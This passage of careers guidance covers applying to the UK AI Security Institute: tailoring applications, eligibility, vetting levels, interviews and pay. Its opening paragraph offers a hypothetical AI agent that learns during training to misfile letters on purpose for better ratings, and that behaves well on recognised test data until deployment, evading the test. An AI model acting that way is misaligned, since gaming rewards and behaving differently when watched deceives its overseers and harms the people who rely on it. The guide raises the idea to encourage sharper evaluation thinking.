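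The brief's careless booking agent is much milder than AISI's example scenarios, which were about losing control of AI systems, such as an agent that deceives its developer or carries out a long cyberattack. This makes the brief weaker evidence for this advert. The applicant could add a paragraph about an agent that had learned to misfile letters on purpose, because a short urgent queue earned it better ratings in training. Such an agent might recognise last year's letters as a test and behave well until the hospital had signed. The recommended test would then miss the problem, and an applicant who points this out shows better judgement than one who only recommends the test.

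### Which career advice carries over

Much of the general advice on applications fits AISI well. *How to become a better applicant in one week*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, is by someone who has worked on seven hiring rounds. In the most recent, just under 800 people applied, and the writer had less than five minutes for each. Bland applications caused more rejections than mistakes did. The writer recommends CV lines that not just anyone could have written, such as one about cutting the time to take on a new client from three weeks to five days. A colleague quoted in the article regretted having once focused on good prose and narrative in cover letters instead of explicitly addressing the selection criteria. Addressing the criteria is especially important at AISI, which publishes them.

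In 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here's what you need to know*, the same writer recalls applicants who praised work that the employer had stopped funding about eight years earlier or had never funded. An AISI applicant who relies only on the agenda could easily make the same mistake.

The advice on referrals applies less well to AISI. The writer counts a strong referral among the most common reasons to say yes, but AISI's published criteria don't include one. Talking to staff is still a good way to learn what a team is doing. Newcomers to AI safety may also be at less of a disadvantage at AISI. The complaint the writer has seen most often is that candidates seem sharp but don't know the field. For Model Transparency, AISI listed familiarity with the alignment literature as useful but did not require it, and the risk modelling team accepted deep knowledge of cyber security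 as an alternative.

People who have hired for other AI safety groups tend to agree that they learn more from a finished project similar to the job's work than from an interesting plan. Some also warn that CV screening is noisy, so an early rejection is weak evidence that the applicant isn't good enough.

An applicant can usually concentrate on one team and still follow AISI's own advice about applying. In the Model Transparency advert, AISI urged people who were unsure whether they met the criteria to apply anyway. For risk modelling, it described the experiences it listed as examples and did not expect one person to have them all. This advice is about whether to apply at all, while concentrating on one team is about what to argue. The two conflict when the deadline is next week and the applicant has not yet done the project that would fill a gap in their evidence. Applying is then probably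 right, because it takes a few hours, the project can go ahead afterwards, and under its 2024 privacy notice AISI keeps unsuccessful applicants' contact details for a year so that it can invite them to apply for other roles. But these are poor reasons to apply to five teams at once with the same CV.

### Common failures

Repeating the agenda's wording is an easy mistake because it feels like tailoring. "I want to quantify uncertainty in the low-data regime" only restates an objective AISI has already written, while "I could not distinguish these two models with forty tasks" addresses the same objective with a finding.

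Some applicants claim to fit several teams, but that space would be better used for a criterion that still lacks evidence. The statistician could truthfully say that small samples are a problem for cyber tests and persuasion experiments as well as for monitoring, but whoever is hiring for Model Transparency does not need someone for cyber tests.

Other applicants propose work that has already been done. If the statistician had offered to save computing power by stopping evaluations early, the person reading the application might have helped build optstop, a tool that already does this. It is safer to name the existing tool and say which problems it leaves unsolved.

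Claims of motivation also need evidence. AISI sometimes lists motivation among its criteria. For risk modelling it wanted a sense of mission and urgency, and for Human Influence a "demonstrable interest" in how AI affects society. A paragraph about worrying over AI demonstrates very little. The hospital brief would count, because someone who wasn't interested wouldn't have spent their weekends on it.

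## Selection, eligibility and ways in without a vacancy

Eligibility is worth checking before tailoring an application, because a nationality or residence requirement can rule out a post that otherwise fits. The rules depend mainly on whether the post is technical. On its careers page, the AI Security Institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. For other posts, applicants must meet the civil service nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

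Applicants who meet those rules also need the right to work in Britain. A Canadian engineer in Toronto could apply for most technical posts and ask for visa sponsorship. But the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Associate* advert, from summer 2026, ruled out sponsorship, so a Canadian policy analyst, though a Commonwealth citizen, would need to get a visa another way.

Some technical posts are much more restricted. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Engineering Lead* post in Chem-Bio was open only to UK nationals, including dual nationals. AISI limited an older post unrelated to biology, *Technical Engagement Lead*, to people who could pass the highest of the usual vetting levels, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The rules can also change between versions of the same job. AISI's *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence* required applicants to meet civil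 service nationality rules, but when AISI advertised a similar six-month post in 2026, it invited applicants of any nationality.

AISI ends most of its adverts with a standard paragraph encouraging people of any nationality to apply, even when an earlier paragraph rules some of them out. The earlier paragraph is more reliable because it is more specific.

### Vetting and residence

Four levels of government vetting matter here, and each adds to the checks of the one before. The checks below come from *National security vetting*, a 2024 government guide, and the residence figures come from AISI's careers page and adverts.

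| Level | What it mainly gives access to | Added checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS) | Ordinary government information | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | None given |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Information or places of interest to terrorists | Security questionnaire, spent convictions, MI5 records | 2 years or more |
| Security Check (SC) | Secret material | Credit and financial history | 2 years or more, or 5 |
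| Developed Vetting (DV) | Top secret material | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | About 10 years |

Everyone AISI hires must meet the baseline standard, and AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass CTC. Chem-Bio roles need much higher clearance. The *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert, which closed on 6 September 2026, required SC and then DV. The application form also asked whether the applicant was a citizen of a Five Eyes country (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand), but did not explain how AISI would use the answer.

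AISI gives conflicting residence requirements for SC. Its careers page says two years or more, while its Chem-Bio adverts say applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five. Somebody who arrived three years ago should email the recruiter before starting the application. A shorter residence may not rule them out, because the requirement is meant to give vetting staff enough records to check. The Welsh Youth Parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), which covers vetting for its own posts, makes the same point. The Strategy Associate advert said the clearance levels were changing, so the table may soon be out of date.

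Vetting can take longer than the rest of the hiring process. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* reports that the baseline check takes weeks or less, while DV may take more than six months. There is no fixed list of reasons for failing a candidate, and assessors consider how open the candidate has been. A candidate who fails loses the provisional job offer but can appeal. The government's *SC* guidance pack advises applicants not to resign from their current job until they have the decision.

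Location can rule people out too. For the Chem-Bio posts, AISI wanted people based in Britain who could work at least nine days a fortnight and come to the London office three days a week.

### Selection for technical posts

After the CV and written statement, technical candidates usually take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, but AISI varies the process by post and candidate. The Chem-Bio engineering lead advert lists only a CV and a 45-minute conversation, while the Misuse Red Team advert lists six stages, as well as meetings with non-technical staff.

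The first conversation is usually a screening call about skills, motivation and fit. Candidates can use the agenda to prepare for this call by choosing one question the team is working on and explaining why they want to work on it. The agenda is much less useful for the technical assessment, which may be a coding test or a take-home exercise. For the Chem-Bio scientist post, AISI planned to have one of its experts discuss the exercise with the candidate afterwards. An interviewer may well ask about approaches the candidate rejected, so it makes sense to keep notes on them.

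The research interview is where reading the agenda and the team's newer papers should help most. Take the statistician from the earlier example, who is applying to Model Transparency. A good way to prepare is to pick a project from the advert and look for how it could go wrong. Suppose the team ranks five models by how easy they are to monitor. That makes ten pairs to compare. If each comparison has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, the chance of at least one false finding is

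$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

if the comparisons are independent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the same models appear in several pairs, but it would still be far above 5%. The statistician could suggest correcting for this, or reporting groups of similar models in place of a strict ranking. This shows more understanding than a summary of the agenda would, and it gives the interviewer something to argue with.

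The behavioural interview covers communication, judgement and working with others, so the agenda is little help in preparing for it. A candidate needs real examples, such as a disagreement with a colleague over whether a result was ready to publish. The final stage is a conversation with senior leaders, which was scheduled for 30 minutes for the Chem-Bio scientist post. They may want to know what a candidate's research would change in practice, and the agenda's account of how AISI influences governments and companies is good preparation. The statistician might work out what to tell a minister who wants to know by tomorrow which of two models is more dangerous, when the data can't show which is.

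### Selection for non-technical posts

Non-technical candidates send a CV and then have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. Some adverts also ask for written answers. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert, for the Societal Impacts team, included three questions, each with a 250-word limit. They covered motivation, delivering something difficult that depended on several people, and which societal risk from AI the team should prioritise.

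That last question rewards someone who knows the agenda and has kept reading. The team's adverts mention completed studies of how people follow chatbots' personal advice and of how humanlike AI encourages relationships. An invented answer might begin:

> I would prioritise people who talk to an AI companion every day. The team has studied how these relationships form. I would next study what happens when a company changes or withdraws the companion, because the government could require companies to warn users first.

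The AI Security Institute's *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* advert for the cyber team had different questions, including what had significantly changed the applicant's view of AI risk. Applicants can't find their answer to that in the research agenda. Their CV also needs to be strong enough without these answers, because AISI warns that it may sift on CVs alone if many people apply.

AISI follows civil service requirements but does not require answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which general advice on civil service interviews recommends for each "behaviour" in the advert. It recommends preparing to talk about past experience and how one would approach the problems of the role. A candidate still needs a specific example for each behaviour, since AISI was assessing "Communicating and Influencing" and "Delivering at Pace" for both the adviser and the associate, but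 should spend as much time preparing to discuss the job itself. For example, the adviser would arrange ethical and legal approvals for research while new models come out every few weeks, so a likely problem to discuss is how to handle a large trial when approval will arrive after the model it is meant to test has been replaced.

Candidates rejected after an interview may still have a chance at a job with the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the copy of its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert on its own job board, AISI said it might consider candidates who narrowly missed out for other posts, possibly at a lower grade. For the associate post, it planned to keep a reserve list for 12 months.

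### Pay

AISI pays technical staff a base salary and a "technical allowance". Both are ordinary salary, but AISI calculates its pension contribution on the base alone. The newest pay bands are on UK AISI's form for the Cyber & Autonomous Systems team, as it stood on 23 November 2026. Level 4, the level AISI expected for most people joining Model Transparency, pays £85,000 to £95,000. Someone at the bottom of the band gets a base of £48,540 and an allowance of £36,460.

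That form leaves out the pension rate, but the careers page still gave it as 28.97% on the same date. The employer's contribution is therefore

$$0.2897\times 48{,}540\approx 14{,}062$$

pounds a year, on top of the £85,000. A reader who applied the rate to the whole salary would expect about £24,600. A colleague at the top of level 4 earns £10,000 more but gets the same contribution, because the base is the same and only the allowance is larger.

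The base salary's share of the total also varies between adverts. In those that closed in June, the level 4 base was £44,195 and the total salary was the same. The higher base adds about £1,260 a year to the pension contribution.

Non-technical pay is much lower. The adviser post paid £44,620 to £52,090, and according to the associate advert, new entrants should expect the bottom of that post's pay band. The employer's pension contribution on a £44,620 salary is £12,926, so pension contributions differ far less than salaries.

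### Why AISI can hire differently

The civil service must normally fill posts through fair and open competition, but the law lets its regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. AISI asked for help with this in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The department also argued that AISI had to be set up quickly and that its specialist skills could not be found across government.

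The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals". These let AISI hire a small number of people for certain types of role without seeking approval each time, if it met agreed conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report on how it used the approvals. The Commission later raised the department's allowance, and publishes the more senior exceptions.

This may let AISI hire somebody it already knows without a full public competition, which would make its standing forms more useful than they look. The Commission also describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so anyone offered a technical job should ask how long the contract lasts and whether it can become permanent. Candidates expected to wait a week, but AISI does not promise that, and anyone who needs Developed Vetting (DV) could wait months.

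### What is open, and what to do if nothing is

On 23 November 2026, AISI's careers page said there were no open technical roles, although it listed a Workplace Technology Engineer under "Platforms". The message is weak evidence that nothing is open, because the page had carried it in March too, and AISI later took applications for several technical posts, including a Misuse Red Team post that was open until 30 September. The only safe check is to look at both the live careers page and AISI's job board on the day.

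When no post fits, there are several other things to try:

| Route | Who it suits | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | People who fit a team but see no suitable post | Contact from AISI if a role arises |
| Job alert | Anyone | An email about new posts, which still require an application |
| Fixed-term research assistant post | Recent master's graduates and early PhD students | A six-month job at AISI |
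| Research grant | Researchers at other organisations | Funding and published work |
| Open-source contribution | Engineers, and researchers who code | Public evidence of skill |

Of these, only the research assistant post is itself a job. The 2026 post in Human Influence could be full-time or part-time and was paid at level 3, which starts at £65,000, but the advert included no guarantee of further work afterwards. An expression of interest is a documented route towards a job, though AISI's forms don't include the number of people hired this way. The Cyber & Autonomous Systems form is open to people at all levels of seniority and requires a CV but no cover letter, so applicants have to show their fit with the team through the CV alone. AISI has a similar form for Chem-Bio, covering fields from synthetic biology to scientific software.

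Grants pay for research outside AISI, and the published terms don't make them a route to employment. According to AISI's *Grants Manager* advert, its three schemes enabled more than £34 million of funding in 2025. One of them, the Alignment Project, offered up to £1 million and is now closed. AISI says on the scheme's page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

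Anyone can contribute to Inspect or another AISI tool at any time without permission, but doing so doesn't guarantee an interview. For Model Transparency, UK AISI counted strong open-source work as a useful sign in engineers but did not require it. Fixing a bug that affects other people's evaluations would be better evidence than correcting typos in the documentation.

UK AISI's August 2026 form on future AI agents is meant for people whose ideas fit none of the agenda's workstreams, if they have hands-on AI research experience and are looking more than a year ahead. The job might be at AISI or in a related government team. These applicants should not force their ideas into a workstream. A researcher who wants to reconstruct, after an incident, what a thousand cooperating agents did could rewrite that as a proposal about today's cyber ranges, but would probably lose what makes it interesting.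 It is better to use the form to explain why the idea will still work when agents are much more capable.
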